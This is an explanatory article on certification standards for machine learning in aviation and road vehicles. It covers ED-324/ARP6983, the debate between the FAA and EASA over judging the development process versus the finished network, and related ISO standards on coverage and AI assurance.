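DO-178C became a common basis for approving software because American and European authorities both accept it. EUROCAE, which publishes European aviation standards, and SAE International, an American engineering body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to provide a similar basis for machine learning. Their standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

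SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, limits the standard's first issue to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and to DAL C at most. Developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment calls for DAL A or B. The committee explains this as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also means the standard doesn't have to replace decision coverage or MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only at those higher levels. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

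The draft introduces a layer called the "machine learning constituent" between the aircraft system and its software. The constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and developers assess it as a single unit. They write requirements for it, set quality criteria for the data, train the model, and then verify both the datasets and the model against their requirements. The work passes to the established standards for software and hardware only after these steps.

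DO-178C therefore still applies to the code that runs the network, including statement coverage at DAL C. For the learned behaviour, the public descriptions of the draft list data requirements, performance requirements and checks that the model keeps its performance when it moves to the aircraft's computer, but no equivalent coverage percentage.

The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is a risky summary, because a network can meet an overall accuracy threshold and still fail every time on a rare case, such as the stop sign with a yellow sticker. A threshold for each important combination of conditions, as in EASA's guidance on pairs, would be stronger.

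The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The public could then review the draft from August until mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

In June 2026, however, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still counted ED-324 among the standards under development. In late October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard was therefore still unpublished about four months after its planned date. The same page gives June 2027 as the target for three supporting documents, including one on use cases, so developers will have to wait longer for worked examples of acceptable evidence than for the objectives.

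The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use ED-324 in its rulemaking. EASA will recognise the standard only if it remains suitable for both aircraft and air traffic management and reflects practice across a wide range of projects.

### Judging the process or the finished network

The FAA's main reservation about ED-324 is that it focuses too much on how developers build a network and not enough on the network itself. Under the FAA's approach, developers would set requirements for characteristics such as expected error and data completeness, then show that the deployed system meets them.

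The argument for judging the finished network is that a developer can document every dataset, follow every step and still produce a bad network, because training can go wrong in ways nobody notices. Good documentation won't protect passengers from that network. Measuring the network is also fairer to developers who get good results with unusual methods.

No test set can include every input, so an authority also wants to know that the development process prevents or catches mistakes. Aviation has relied on this reasoning for decades. DO-178C consists mainly of objectives for the development process, including objectives for structural coverage.

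Test results and development records are each difficult to interpret without the other. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure means much less if the developer tried 20 networks on those same tests and kept the one that passed. That history is in the development records and can't be recovered from the finished network. But records of careful data collection can't show that network C brakes too late.

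The two sides are therefore closer than their stated positions suggest. EASA's objectives include repeated measurements of the finished network, and SAE and EUROCAE describe their own draft as performance-based. The FAA's data completeness requirement is largely about process, since it applies to the data used to create a model. The remaining disagreement is about which evidence should matter most when an authority decides whether to approve a product.

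Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the disagreement might force manufacturers to go through certification twice, and that the expense could stop them from using machine learning at all. They recommend that both authorities accept the joint standard once it is ready, recognise each other's findings under their existing safety agreement, and work together on pilot projects. The pilot projects seem particularly useful, because both authorities would have to judge the same evidence for the same network.

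### Cars and general software testing

The automotive industry also treats code and learned behaviour separately. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. For unit tests, its 2018 edition highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B, branch coverage at B, C and D, and MC/DC at D. If coverage is too low, developers have to add tests or justify the gap.

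These recommendations make sense for a car's ordinary software and for the code that runs a neural network. But they have the same weakness as in aviation when applied to what the network has learned.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI part, manage its datasets throughout their life, and test the result. They then build an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A coverage figure can be part of that evidence, but the developers have to explain what it contributes. This is sensible because the connection between coverage measures and faults varies so much from one network to another.

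General testing guidance has been more favourable to neuron coverage. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, notes that a single test usually gives full statement coverage of a neural network. It describes several alternatives, including neuron coverage and measures based on changes of sign or value, such as sign-sign coverage. But the report sets no requirements, so testers can't cite it as proof that 100 percent neuron coverage is enough. ISO and IEC have since begun a separate series on testing AI, numbered 42119, to develop this guidance further.

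Government approval of cars that use machine learning is less settled. In March 2025, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations took up a proposal, recorded in the GlobalAutoRegs database, to set up a group that would review existing standards and research and write a guide to best practice. According to the proposal, manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, but the authorities that approve them lack a frame of reference for auditing how the manufacturers developed the AI. Until they have one, they will have to rely more on tests of the finished vehicle.
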